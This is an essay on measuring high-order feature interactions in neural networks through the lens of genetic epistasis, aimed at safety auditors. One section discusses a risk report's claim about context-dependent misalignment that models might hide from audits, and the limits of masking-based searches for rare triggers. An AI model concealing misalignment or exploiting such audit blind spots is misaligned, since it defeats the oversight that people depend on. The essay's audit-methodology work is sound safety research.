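# Measuring high-order feature interactions in neural networks: what the study of epistasis teaches safety auditors

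## What an interaction is and what a safety audit needs to know about it

An interaction in a neural network is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not account for. For example, adding either of two sentences to a prompt may leave a language model's answer unchanged, while adding both changes it. Researchers look for such effects by running the model on many versions of one input, each with different parts removed. Geneticists have worked for much longer on the same problem, which they call epistasis, where the effect of a mutation depends on which other mutations are present. They have learned that noise, the choice of a reference and the choice of a measuring scale can create an interaction or hide one.

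A model that behaves well when each suspicious element appears alone may behave badly when several appear together, and as elements are added there are soon too many combinations to test. Safety auditors therefore need to know whether anyone can estimate interactions among many elements well enough to support a claim that a model is safe.

### One function, two readings

Both fields study the same mathematical object, a function f of n items that can each be in one of two states, 0 or 1. The function gives a number for each of the 2^n combinations.

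Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, write a genotype as a string of zeros and ones, with 0 for an unmutated site and 1 for a mutated site, and f gives the value of a measured trait. One of their examples has three mutations, two in part of the protein PSD95 and one in the short peptide that this part binds, which makes eight genotypes to measure. The trait is how tightly the protein and peptide bind.

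For a network, the items are features, which are parts of the input that an auditor can switch between two states. For example, the auditor can keep a word or an image patch (1) or mask it (0). The value of f is a number obtained from the network, such as the logit of an answer (its raw score before conversion to a probability) or a grade for the text that the model writes. Evaluating f on one combination of states takes one model run. Until recently, methods for estimating interactions could handle only about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handled about 1,000 on large language models by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter.

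### A two-feature example

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that must send a contract to Alice. Its prompt includes a trusted directory lookup and a stale address from memory. Suppose an auditor switches these two features on and off and records the log-odds of the correct recipient (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else). The numbers here are hypothetical.

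| Directory lookup | Stale address | Log-odds of correct recipient | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | 27% |
| on | off | 5 | 99% |
| off | on | −4 | 2% |
| on | on | 5 | 99% |

Starting from the prompt with neither, the lookup adds 6 and the stale address takes away 3. If the features were additive, each would contribute the same amount whatever the state of the other, and the prompt with both would score −1 + 6 − 3 = 2. It scores 5. The interaction is the difference:

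f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 5 − 5 + 4 − 1 = 3

The formula can also be regrouped to show how the stale address's effect changes when the lookup is present, which is from −3 to 0. This is close to the oldest meaning of epistasis, which Poelwijk and colleagues trace to William Bateson, where one mutation hides the effect of variation at another site. An auditor who deletes one feature at a time from the full prompt will see the score stay at 5 without the stale address and conclude that the address does nothing. The address does harm only when the lookup fails. The interaction is positive, meaning that the pair does better than the additive prediction, yet it points to a weakness, so the sign of an interaction is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

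The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, and "high order" means three or more. A third-order interaction is the amount by which the interaction between two features changes when a third is switched on. Computing it takes eight model runs. It equals the output with all three features on, minus the outputs for the three pairs, plus the outputs for the three single features, minus the output with none. Poelwijk and colleagues point out that higher-order interactions can exist even when lower-order ones are absent. The simplest example is a conjunction, an effect that occurs only when every feature in a set is present. Suppose the output is 1 when three features are all on and 0 otherwise. Measured from the empty prompt, all single effects and pairwise interactions are zero and the third-order interaction is 1, so an auditor who tested only single features and pairs would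 find no effect.

All these numbers depend on the state of the features the auditor is not testing, which is called the background. The email prompt also contains an untrusted note naming other recipients, and the interaction between lookup and stale address might be larger with that note present, or might vanish. An auditor can measure the interaction against a single background or average it over all of them (the Walsh-Hadamard transform does the averaging in one calculation). Network researchers have proposed several rules, called interaction indices, for assigning a number to each set of features, and these rules differ in how they treat the background.

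Additivity is attractive mainly because it reduces the number of measurements needed. *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes* (Bank, 2022) gives the example of ten sites with two states each, which make 1,024 genotypes. If the effects are additive, ten measurements are enough to predict the rest, or eleven if the reference genotype also needs measuring. If every genotype has a value unrelated to its neighbours', all 1,024 need measuring. Any method that uses fewer runs than there are combinations relies on the network being nearer the additive end, or at least orderly in some other way.

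### Three claims an auditor might make

A presence claim, that a particular interaction drives a particular output, is the least demanding kind of claim. Testing it for a set of k features in one background takes 2^k model runs, which is four for a pair and 32 for a set of five. The auditor also has to choose a sensible score and show that the interaction is larger than the noise. The prompt may have hundreds of other parts, but they are held fixed as the background and don't add to the number of runs.

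An auditor who makes an inventory claim lists the main interactions for a given input, and so also makes a claim about every set of features left off the list. Eight features form 255 non-empty sets, and 256 runs are enough to calculate the value of each. With 20 features there are more than a million sets. With 1,000 features the number of sets has 302 digits, and the claim then depends on sparsity, the assumption that only a few interactions are large.

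An absence claim is a claim that no dangerous interaction exists on any input, including inputs that nobody has tested. People usually hope to get this kind of claim from a safety audit.

Two audits from July 2026 used interaction estimates, and neither comes close to claiming that interactions are absent. Liao and colleagues built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action. Each task has eight removable pieces of evidence, so they could score all 256 subsets. Scoring three targets per task (the choice of tool and two arguments) gives 345,600 scores per model. They ranked the 92 possible interactions of order three or lower and kept the strongest 50. Their main summary leaves out the 163 sets of four or more features, although they had the runs needed to compute those interactions.

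Liao and colleagues measured how much of the interaction strength involved evidence that had no authority to decide the action and that competed with the right answer. The share was higher than with randomly shuffled labels when they averaged over backgrounds, but close to chance when they measured it around the full prompt. The finding therefore concerns prompts with some evidence missing, and they treat the interactions as a secondary diagnostic. Their main evidence comes from a simpler test, in which they changed only the label on a statement, from trusted to untrusted, and checked whether the agent's action changed. It did in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct action and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that action.

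The other audit, *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), is more directly relevant to interaction order. On DDXPlus, a collection of diagnostic cases, reviewers judged 11 interactions to be invalid or shortcut-like. Testing findings one at a time found none of the 11, and testing pairs found four. This is decent evidence that low-order tests miss bad interactions, but it doesn't show that third order is enough. The 11 came from the third-order results, so they could not include a bad interaction among four findings. Most of the interactions were harmless, so someone still has to read them and decide which are bad. Across five models, 86.6% to 89.6% of the interaction strength on DDXPlus came from findings that plausibly supported a diagnosis together or favoured competing ones, which is roughly what a doctor would want.

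### What masking one prompt cannot find

More model runs cannot fully support a claim that an interaction is absent, because masking a prompt yields only pieces of that prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears together with a certain date, and the prompt under test has the date but not the phrase. None of the 2^n masked versions contains the phrase, so even a complete, noise-free table of their outputs would show nothing wrong. A prompt of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) has about 10^30 masked versions, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of that length.

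An auditor can test a suspect feature by adding it to the prompt and switching it on and off. Liao and colleagues did this in their main experiment, adding one statement at a time to an otherwise fixed prompt. A competing statement lowered the correct target's score by 2.079 when the statement was labeled trusted and by 1.098 when it was labeled untrusted. The second drop is the worrying one because, under the task's rules, an untrusted statement should not decide anything. But an auditor can only use this method to test features they have already thought of. Masking parts of many different prompts also helps, but only with features those prompts contain.

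Developers make claims of roughly this kind. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that expected harm from "unknown severe context-dependent misalignment" is low. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains that "context-dependent" means the bad behaviour appears on specific inputs and not across a wide range of them. Anthropic's claim is weaker than saying there is no such misalignment, but it has the same difficulty, because the evidence comes from inputs and situations that somebody observed. On the post's reading, much of the argument rests on treating the lack of observed misalignment as a sign that there is little of it, which works only if the models are unlikely to be able to hide it. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find, and more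 harmful, than it expects.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the document and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the assessment came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk.

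When a search finds no dangerous interactions, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find them if they existed. An auditor who reports finding none should therefore state the probability that the search would have detected an interaction of a given size and order on a given set of inputs. Without that probability, readers can't tell whether the model has no such interactions or the search was too weak to find them.

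### Where the genetic analogy holds and where it fails

The Harsanyi interaction that Liao and colleagues compute from the empty prompt is the same alternating sum that biochemists use for sets of mutations. Some of the warnings about epistasis also apply to audits. Bank reports that the epistasis found in experiments depends on the fitness measure, the mutations the experimenter picked and the environment. An auditor likewise chooses a score, a way of dividing the prompt into features, and the fixed text around them. Mutations chosen because each is beneficial alone in one reference organism tend to show more epistasis than mutations that accumulated one after another during adaptation. An auditor who selects features because each one changed the output alone may introduce a similar bias.

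The most obvious difference is that an auditor can take many more measurements than a geneticist. The experiments in Bank's review measure tens to thousands of genotypes, whereas a network can run millions of times. If the model takes little compute to run, an auditor can test every combination of 20 features (1,048,576 runs). A logit also comes out the same, or very nearly the same, each time, so the auditor can skip much of the statistical work that geneticists do to handle measurement error.

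The noise returns when the auditor samples text from the model and has a second model grade it, because the output is then a rate estimated from a limited number of samples. With 100 samples per combination and a true rate of 50%, each rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a pairwise interaction, which combines four rates, has a standard error of 10 points. More samples shrink this error, but they don't correct a grader that misgrades the text from one particular combination of features, which can produce an interaction that the audited model does not have.

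The two-state description also fits text less well than it fits proteins. Poelwijk and colleagues adopt it for clarity, although a protein site can hold any of 20 amino acids. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, and "kept or masked" covers only one of the many possible contrasts.

In genetic studies, 0 usually stands for the original, working protein, but in a prompt it stands for removed text. Many masked prompts are fragments that no user would write and that resemble little in the training data, so the model's output on them may show little more than how it handles broken text. Liao and colleagues reduce this problem by removing whole pieces of evidence and leaving the instructions, tool descriptions and output format intact, but they accept that some of their reduced prompts no longer determine a right answer.

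Geneticists and auditors often want different things from measuring interactions. Bank writes that epistasis tends to appear as a noise term in quantitative genetics, which is reasonable for predicting a trait across a population. A conjunction of ten features is active in only one of 1,024 combinations, so it barely affects an average over all of them, but it may be the only interaction that matters to an auditor looking for a rare trigger.

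## Computing interactions from a complete set of measurements

An auditor who has run the model on all 2^n combinations of n features can work out every interaction by addition and subtraction. Researchers calculate either reference-based coefficients, which describe how features combine in a single chosen background, or Walsh coefficients, which average over all backgrounds. This choice can make the amount of high-order interaction in the same table of outputs look very different.

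### The alternating sum

Write f(T) for the output when the features in the set T are on and all others are off. The reference-based coefficient of a set S is

a(S) = sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · f(T)

where |S| is the number of features in S. The signs alternate with the size of the subset, as they did in the earlier formulas for two and three features.

Adding up the coefficients reproduces the outputs exactly. For example, the output with three features on equals the baseline plus three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction.

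Biochemists call this calculation a mutant cycle, and network researchers call it a Möbius transform. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They take f to be the log-odds of a particular next token, and they mask a word by replacing its embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with a fixed baseline. In one of their examples, the words "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the log-odds of the next word being "variation". They split f into two parts and transform each separately, so their numbers are not plain alternating sums of the model's output.

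### Averaging over every background

For the Walsh coefficient, give each feature i a variable σ_i that is +1 when the feature is off and −1 when it is on. Then

w(S) = 2^(−n) · sum, over all 2^n combinations x, of f(x) · (the product of σ_i for the features i in S)

The product is 1 for the empty set, so the coefficient is the mean output. For a single feature, the coefficient is half the difference between the average output without the feature and the average output with it. For a larger set, the product is +1 when an even number of its features are on and −1 when an odd number are. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in language models, therefore describes the same calculation as a transform onto a parity basis.

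A Walsh coefficient is smaller than the interaction it represents. Multiplying it by (−2)^|S| gives the background-averaged coefficient, e(S), which is the mean of the alternating sum for S over every background formed by the other features. The minus sign appears only because "on" is coded as −1. Some papers code "on" as +1, so coefficients of odd order can have opposite signs in two papers even when their results agree.

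### Eight binding energies

Poelwijk and colleagues do both calculations for the PSD95 protein and its peptide. The mutation T-2F changes the peptide, while H372A and G330T change the protein. The output is binding energy in kcal/mol. More negative energies mean tighter binding, and a difference of 1.34 is a factor of ten in binding strength. The energies and the next two columns below come from their table, and the last two columns are calculated by dividing by powers of two and squaring.

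| Mutations present | Binding energy | Reference-based | Background-averaged | Walsh | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −8.17 | −8.17 | −7.24 | −7.24 | – |
| G330T | −7.58 | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.26 | 8% |
| H372A | −6.13 | 2.05 | 0.23 | −0.12 | 2% |
| H372A, G330T | −6.24 | −0.70 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| T-2F | −5.96 | 2.22 | −0.41 | 0.21 | 5% |
| T-2F, G330T | −7.70 | −2.33 | −1.50 | −0.38 | 17% |
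| T-2F, H372A | −7.67 | −3.76 | −2.92 | −0.73 | 64% |
| all three | −8.45 | 1.67 | 1.67 | −0.21 | 5% |

The three-way interaction is

−8.45 + 7.67 + 7.70 + 6.24 − 5.96 − 6.13 − 7.58 + 8.17 = 1.66

The published figure is 1.67, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded energies. Its standard deviation is 0.25, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the interaction. The two methods agree on this term because, with only three sites, no background remains to average over.

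They give different values for the pairs. In the original protein, T-2F and H372A interact at −7.67 + 5.96 + 6.13 − 8.17 = −3.75 (−3.76 in the table). When G330T is also present, the same pair interacts at −8.45 + 7.70 + 6.24 − 7.58 = −2.09. The average of the two values is −2.92, and their difference is the three-way interaction. The pairwise interaction is large in either background. In the original protein, each mutation alone weakens binding by about 2 kcal/mol, so an additive prediction for the pair would be −3.90. The measured energy is −7.67, which means the protein binds roughly 600 times more tightly than predicted.

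The single effect of T-2F even changes sign. It is +2.22 in the original protein, −0.12 with G330T present, −1.54 with H372A present and −2.21 with both. In other words, the mutation weakens binding about 45-fold in the original protein and strengthens it about 14-fold in the H372A protein. The average of −0.41 describes neither case well. (The article's text gives the 2.22 figure the index 010, which in the table belongs to H372A. The correct index for T-2F is 100.)

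### The Hadamard matrix and the fast algorithm

Listing the 2^n outputs in binary order (000, 001, 010 and so on) turns the whole Walsh calculation into one matrix multiplication. The matrix is the Hadamard matrix H, whose entries are all +1 or −1. Each matrix is built from four copies of the previous one, starting from the single number 1:

H(n+1) = [ H(n), H(n) ; H(n), −H(n) ]

where the semicolon begins the lower row of blocks. For two features this gives

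| Set S | Neither on | Only second on | Only first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second feature | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| first feature | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| both features | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column of H stands for a combination of features and each row for a set S. Multiplying the outputs by H and dividing by 2^n gives all the Walsh coefficients at once. To get background-averaged coefficients, Poelwijk and colleagues replace the division by 2^n with multiplication by a diagonal matrix V, whose entry for a set of order q is (−1)^q / 2^(n−q). Multiplying the outputs by a similar matrix, defined by G(n+1) = [ G(n), 0 ; −G(n), G(n) ], gives the reference-based coefficients.

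Multiplying by the full matrix would take about 4^n steps. The block structure allows a much faster method that makes one pass for each feature. Each pass takes every pair of numbers whose combinations differ only in that feature and replaces the pair with its sum and its difference. All n passes together take n·2^n additions and subtractions. Here are the three passes for the binding energies, with the digits standing for T-2F, H372A and G330T in that order.

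| Combination | Energy | After G330T pass | After H372A pass | After T-2F pass | Divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | −8.17 | −15.75 | −28.12 | −57.90 | −7.24 |
| 001 | −7.58 | −0.59 | −0.48 | 2.04 | 0.26 |
| 010 | −6.13 | −12.37 | −3.38 | −0.92 | −0.12 |
| 011 | −6.24 | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 100 | −5.96 | −13.66 | −29.78 | 1.66 | 0.21 |
| 101 | −7.70 | 1.74 | 2.52 | −3.00 | −0.38 |
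| 110 | −7.67 | −16.12 | 2.46 | −5.84 | −0.73 |
| 111 | −8.45 | 0.78 | 0.96 | −1.66 | −0.21 |

The fast method also gives the reference-based coefficients if, in each pair, we keep the number without the feature and subtract it from the number with the feature. For 20 features, the fast method needs about 21 million operations, while using the full matrix needs more than a trillion. An ordinary computer can do 21 million operations almost instantly, so the obstacle is running the model a million times, not the arithmetic.

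### Converting one form into the other

Multiplying H by itself gives 2^n times the identity matrix, so applying the transform twice returns the original outputs, up to that factor. No information is lost in either direction. Poelwijk and colleagues prove that G = V·Xᵀ·H, where Xᵀ is a matrix of zeros and ones that adds up, for each set S, the terms of all sets containing S. For individual coefficients, the conversion is

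e(S) = sum, over every set T containing S, of a(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

a(S) = sum, over every set T containing S, of e(T) · (−1/2)^(|T| − |S|)

For the pair T-2F and H372A, the first formula gives −3.76 + 1.67/2 = −2.92, allowing for rounding. For T-2F alone, it gives 2.22 − (3.76 + 2.33)/2 + 1.67/4 = −0.41.

Both formulas use the coefficients of every larger set. An auditor who has computed reference-based coefficients only up to third order therefore cannot convert them into averages without assuming that all higher-order coefficients are zero.

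An interaction that is simple in one form can also be complicated in the other. If a conjunction of ten features raises the output from 0 to 1, it has one nonzero reference-based coefficient, equal to 1, but 1,024 Walsh coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. The reverse is true of parity, where the output is +1 when an even number of the ten features are on and −1 when an odd number are. Parity has one nonzero Walsh coefficient, but its reference-based coefficients are all nonzero and double in size with each order, up to 1,024 for the full set, although the output is always −1 or 1. So the claim that a network has "only a few" interactions means little unless the researcher says which form they used.

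### How scaling changes which interactions look important

The parity example shows that coefficients can grow with order for purely arithmetical reasons. This matters for the other main example in Poelwijk and colleagues, on four mutations in the Shaker potassium channel. The output is the energy of opening the channel's pore, measured for all 16 combinations. The first two columns of numbers below are Poelwijk and colleagues' averages of absolute values. The third is recomputed from their data, and the fourth is what 16 unrelated numbers would give on average.

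| Order | Reference-based | Background-averaged | Share of variance | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.94 | 1.63 | 52% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.91 | 1.98 | 24% | 40% |
| 3 | 11.08 | 1.79 | 5% | 27% |
| 4 | 19.07 | 19.07 | 19% | 7% |

Poelwijk and colleagues conclude from the background-averaged column that the fourth-order term dominates and all lower terms are weak. They take this as a sign that the four sites act as one cooperative unit.

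Measuring each term by its share of the variance gives a different result. The rows of the Hadamard matrix are orthogonal, so the squares of the Walsh coefficients, excluding the mean, add up to the variance of the output over all combinations. The fourth-order coefficient of 19.07 becomes 19.07/16 = 1.19 in Walsh form, and its square is 19% of the variance. The single effects together account for 52%, and one mutation, E395A, accounts for 41% alone.

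The four-way interaction is still real and unusually large. Its standard deviation is only 0.81, it is the second largest of the 15 terms, and its share is nearly three times what unrelated numbers would give. But on the background-averaged scale, 16 unrelated numbers with the same spread would typically produce a fourth-order coefficient of about 11. Much of the contrast with the lower orders therefore comes from the scale.

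The effect is stronger in *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure*, by Wistrand-Yuen, Knopp and colleagues (2018). The researchers built *Salmonella* strains with all 32 combinations of five mutations and measured how much streptomycin each could withstand. The mutations' separate effects predicted a 36-fold increase in resistance for the strain with all five, but the observed increase was more than 220-fold. The researchers report that interactions get stronger with order and that the five-way interaction is the strongest.

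After taking base-2 logarithms of the resistance values in their table and applying the Walsh transform, we find that single effects account for 97% of the variance. One gene, *gidB*, accounts for 72%, and the five-way interaction for about 0.1%. The true five-way share is probably higher because the most resistant strain exceeded the top of the measuring range, but it would stay below 1% even if that strain's resistance were four times the recorded limit.

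Both descriptions of the *Salmonella* data are correct. Variance measures a term's importance across all 32 strains, where the five-way interaction matters little. But it matters to a doctor whose patient is infected with the fivefold mutant, because that strain is more than six times as resistant as the separate effects predict. An auditor looking for a rare trigger is in the doctor's position. In the ten-feature conjunction, the ten-way Walsh term accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance, even though the reference-based coefficient is the full size of the effect. Unscaled coefficients are therefore better than variance shares for finding triggers, provided the auditor compares each one with what noise would produce at the same order, since noise grows with order too.

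Scaling also affects how coefficients rank by size. In *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography*, Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2018) ranked the Walsh coefficients of 16 complete biological datasets by absolute size. They expected low orders to come first. The rankings correlated positively with that ordering in all 16 datasets, and the correlation was statistically significant in eight after correction for multiple tests. Background-averaged coefficients are larger than Walsh coefficients by a factor of 2 to the power of their order, so ranking them instead would move the high-order terms up the list.

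The Walsh ranking is clearly justified for predicting outputs. Weinreich and colleagues prove that keeping the m largest Walsh coefficients leaves less unexplained variance than keeping any other m.

### What happens when the high orders are dropped

Keeping only the low-order terms also produces different errors in the two forms. Dropping the three-way term from the reference-based description of the PSD95 data leaves seven of the eight predictions exact, but the prediction for the triple mutant is wrong by 1.67. Dropping it from the Walsh description makes all eight predictions wrong by 0.21, and the total squared error is eight times smaller.

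When the reference is the fully masked prompt, the full prompt is the combination farthest from it. Truncating the reference-based form can therefore cause the largest error on the full prompt, which is the only one of these inputs a user would send.

Rotrattanadumrong and Yokobayashi (2022), in *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network*, compared the two forms on a much larger set. They measured all 65,536 combinations of 16 mutations in a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme. The first- and second-order background-averaged terms, 0.2% of all the terms, explained 54% of the variance in log activity. Adding the third-order terms raised this to about 72%, and a nearly perfect fit required terms up to the seventh order. When they measured coefficients relative to the original ribozyme instead, they needed almost all the terms for similar accuracy.

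This result is less encouraging for an auditor than for someone who wants a compact summary, because there are more than 26,000 terms up to seventh order. Some of the high-order terms may also reflect experimental error, since each activity value is the mean of only two measurements.

### Features with more than two states

So far every feature has been on or off. When a site has more states, one option is to ignore the extra ones. Weinreich and colleagues did this for a few sites, picking two states at random and analysing only the data for those states.

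Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024), in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, keep all the states. Their method compares each alternative state with the original one and averages over every state of the other sites. For one site with three states, the matrix becomes

```
1   1   1
1  −1   0
1   0  −1
```

The zeros leave out the state that a given comparison doesn't use. The same kind of block recursion produces larger matrices, and sites may have different numbers of states.

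Faure and colleagues show why the extra states matter with an example from a transfer RNA, an RNA molecule that cells use to build proteins. Two of its positions normally hold the bases G and C, which pair with each other. They give the fitness of all nine combinations of three bases at each position, measured relative to the original. Changing G to A lowers fitness by 0.13, changing C to A lowers it by 0.14, and making both changes lowers it by 0.80. The interaction is −0.80 + 0.13 + 0.14 = −0.53. Changing G to T instead lowers fitness by 0.19, but combining that with the change from C to A leaves fitness at its original level, because T and A also pair. The interaction is then +0.33. A two-state study would have found either a harmful interaction or a compensating one, depending on which replacement for G the experimenter picked.

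The same problem arises with text, where an interaction measured by masking a word need not appear when another word replaces it.

With more than two states per position, the columns of the new matrix are no longer orthogonal, as Faure and colleagues note, so the squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance. The number of combinations also rises quickly. Ten DNA positions with four possible bases each have 1,048,576 combinations, the same number as 20 on-off features. Two positions in a prompt, each of which can hold any of 50,000 tokens, have 2.5 billion.

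### Why the complete method stops at about 20 features

Each extra on-off feature doubles the number of measurements in a complete set. The ribozyme study reached 16 features, and the largest complete datasets that Weinreich and colleagues list have 1,048,576 genotypes. Faure and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no experimental method could comprehensively map more than a few million genotypes.

For networks, the number of runs needed also doubles with each added feature. At a hypothetical 100 runs per second, 20 features take about three hours, 30 take four months and 40 take roughly 350 years. A thousandfold speed-up in hardware would allow only about ten more features in the same time.

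Researchers who want a complete table therefore reduce the number of features first. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) divides each image into 64 patches and picks 10 at random from the central region, so each image requires 1,024 runs. The resulting coefficients cover every interaction among those 10 patches, but none that involve the other 54.

Grouping is the usual alternative for text. Lou and colleagues allow a feature to be a token, a word or a phrase. An auditor could divide a 1,000-word prompt into 20 passages of 50 words and compute every interaction among the passages. But if two words in the same passage are harmful only together, their interaction will appear as the effect of a single passage, and the auditor will have no sign that the words interacted.

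## Choosing the background

Geneticists disagree about whether high-order interactions are common, partly because they measure against different backgrounds. In 2018, Weinreich and colleagues described such interactions as commonplace in nature. In 2024, another group reanalysed 20 protein datasets and attributed almost all of the variation to single effects and pairwise interactions. If neural networks behaved like those proteins, an auditor could test pairs of features and expect to miss little, at least on average.

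### Twenty protein datasets

Park, Metzger and Thornton, in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024), collected measurements on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and several other kinds of protein. In each dataset, 3 to 16 sites varied, with 2 to 20 amino acids per site, giving 32 to 160,000 possible genotypes. They accepted a dataset only if repeated measurements agreed closely (r² above 0.9) and covered at least 40% of the possible genotypes. They also included three small datasets in which other researchers had reported high-order epistasis.

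A method called reference-free analysis averages over all backgrounds. The effect of an amino acid is the mean output of all genotypes that contain it, minus the mean output of all genotypes. The interaction within a combination of amino acids is the mean output of all genotypes that contain the combination, minus the overall mean and the effects of its individual amino acids and smaller combinations. When each site has only two states, these terms are the Walsh coefficients, up to sign.

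For each dataset, they fitted a model with single effects, then added pairs, then triples. Every model also included a sigmoid curve to account for the assay's upper and lower limits, and the results depend heavily on that curve. They scored the models by cross-validation, fitting each model to a random part of the data and predicting the rest.

Single effects explained a median of 0.91 of the variance, and more than 0.75 in all but four datasets. Adding pairs raised the median to 0.96 and the lowest value to 0.92. Triples added a median of 0.02 and never more than 0.04.

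A model can score well on average and still predict a few genotypes badly, so Park and colleagues also looked for outliers. They counted the genotypes whose measured value differed from the pairwise prediction by more than 20% of the output's range. Six datasets had none, and in the others the share was between 0.02% and 2%. Some of these outliers may be measurement errors.

The models were also sparse, with 6 to 44 terms enough for 90% accuracy in every dataset except GB1, a part of protein G that binds antibodies. The experimenters had chosen the four GB1 sites because they were rich in interactions.

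Park and colleagues got very different results from the same data when they measured the effects of mutations relative to the original protein. They calculated coefficients up to first, second and third order and used them to predict the phenotypes of genotypes with more mutations. The median variance explained was below 0.2 at all three orders, which would mean that high-order epistasis accounts for most of the variation.

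### The objections

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) responded to an early version of this work in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They had produced several of the 20 datasets and reported high-order epistasis in them.

Dupic and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair to the reference-based form. Park and colleagues had calculated each reference-based coefficient from a handful of measurements by subtraction, whereas most of the original studies had fitted the coefficients to all the data at once by least squares. For two-state sites, Dupic and colleagues show that least-squares fits of the two forms give identical predictions when stopped at the same order. Any sum of products of 0/1 variables up to third order, for example, can be rewritten as a sum of products of +1/−1 variables up to third order. Both fits therefore minimize the total squared prediction error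 over the same set of functions, so they produce the same function.

They also consider the name "reference-free" misleading, because averaged coefficients depend on which sites the experimenter varied. Fixing or adding a site changes the set of backgrounds and so can change every average. In the PSD95 data, the mutation T-2F changes the binding energy by −0.41 kcal/mol when averaged over the states of both other sites. If the experimenters had never varied G330T, the average would have been (2.22 − 1.54)/2 = +0.34, and the mutation would have appeared to weaken binding instead of strengthening it. An auditor who adds an eleventh feature to a study of ten could likewise find that an average effect changes sign.

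Dupic and colleagues' last objection is that the variance explained by high-order interactions can understate their importance. They simulated a protein with 12 sites in which the third-order terms had the same total magnitude as the single effects and as the pairwise terms. Adding the third-order terms to the model barely raised the variance explained. They argue that real high-order interactions could likewise be widespread, and could affect which paths evolution can take, while adding little to the variance explained. In their data on the antibody CR9114 and an influenza protein, cross-validation favoured a fifth-order model. Some fifth-order coefficients reached 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, roughly a threefold change in binding strength.

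### The reply

In *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture* (December 2024), Park, Metzger and Thornton accept that least-squares fits of the two forms make the same predictions and that one set of coefficients can be converted into the other, but they deny that this makes the two analyses equivalent. In their view, a least-squares fit estimates the averaged coefficients correctly but gives misleading estimates of the reference-based ones.

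Both teams illustrate their case with the same small table, in which the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Measured from the state with neither feature, each single effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. A least-squares fit that includes only single effects gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and explains 67% of the variance. That 0.5 is the average of the feature's effect when the other feature is absent (0) and when it is present (1).

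More generally, if a regression on complete data stops at order K, its coefficients of order K are exactly the background-averaged interactions, even when the features are coded as 0 and 1. Auditors often summarise a network by fitting a regression to its outputs on masked prompts, but they should not read the coefficients as effects measured from the fully masked prompt.

Park and colleagues describe a second problem with fitting every order. They simulated five sites with three states each, set all fifth-order interactions to zero, and added a little noise. The full reference-based fit produced fifth-order estimates that were much larger than all the others. A five-way reference-based coefficient adds and subtracts 32 measurements, so its error is √32 (about 5.7) times that of one measurement. Park and colleagues argue that the two problems together make high-order terms look large even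 though they explain almost no variance.

That warning is fair, but it does not refute the CR9114 result. The favoured model includes interactions among up to five of the 16 sites, so each fifth-order coefficient is an average over 2^11 = 2,048 backgrounds, and its error is about one-eighth that of a single measurement. Noise alone would produce a coefficient of 0.5 only if individual measurements were off by roughly a factor of ten. A ceiling in the assay is a more plausible source of spurious interactions, and Park and colleagues argue that this dataset has one.

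### Which points are mathematics

Four points are settled because each is a theorem or follows directly from the definitions. With complete data and two-state features, least-squares fits of the same order agree in every prediction. Among all models of a given order, the averaged form leaves the least unexplained variance. A reference-based description depends on the choice of reference, and an averaged description depends on the set of varied features.

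The remaining disagreement is about which question to ask. Park and colleagues want to know how sequence determines function across all possible variants, so an average over all variants is the natural summary. Dupic and colleagues often want to know what happened as one antibody evolved from its ancestor, which depends on the effects of mutations in the backgrounds where they occurred. Park and colleagues do accept reference-based coefficients for studying variants close to one protein, provided that researchers calculate the coefficients directly and treat the high-order ones with caution.

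Much of the case against reference-based coefficients rests on measurement noise, but a network's logits have almost none. An auditor who records logits can therefore calculate a five-way reference-based coefficient from 32 runs without measurement error building up, although the coefficient will still describe only one background.

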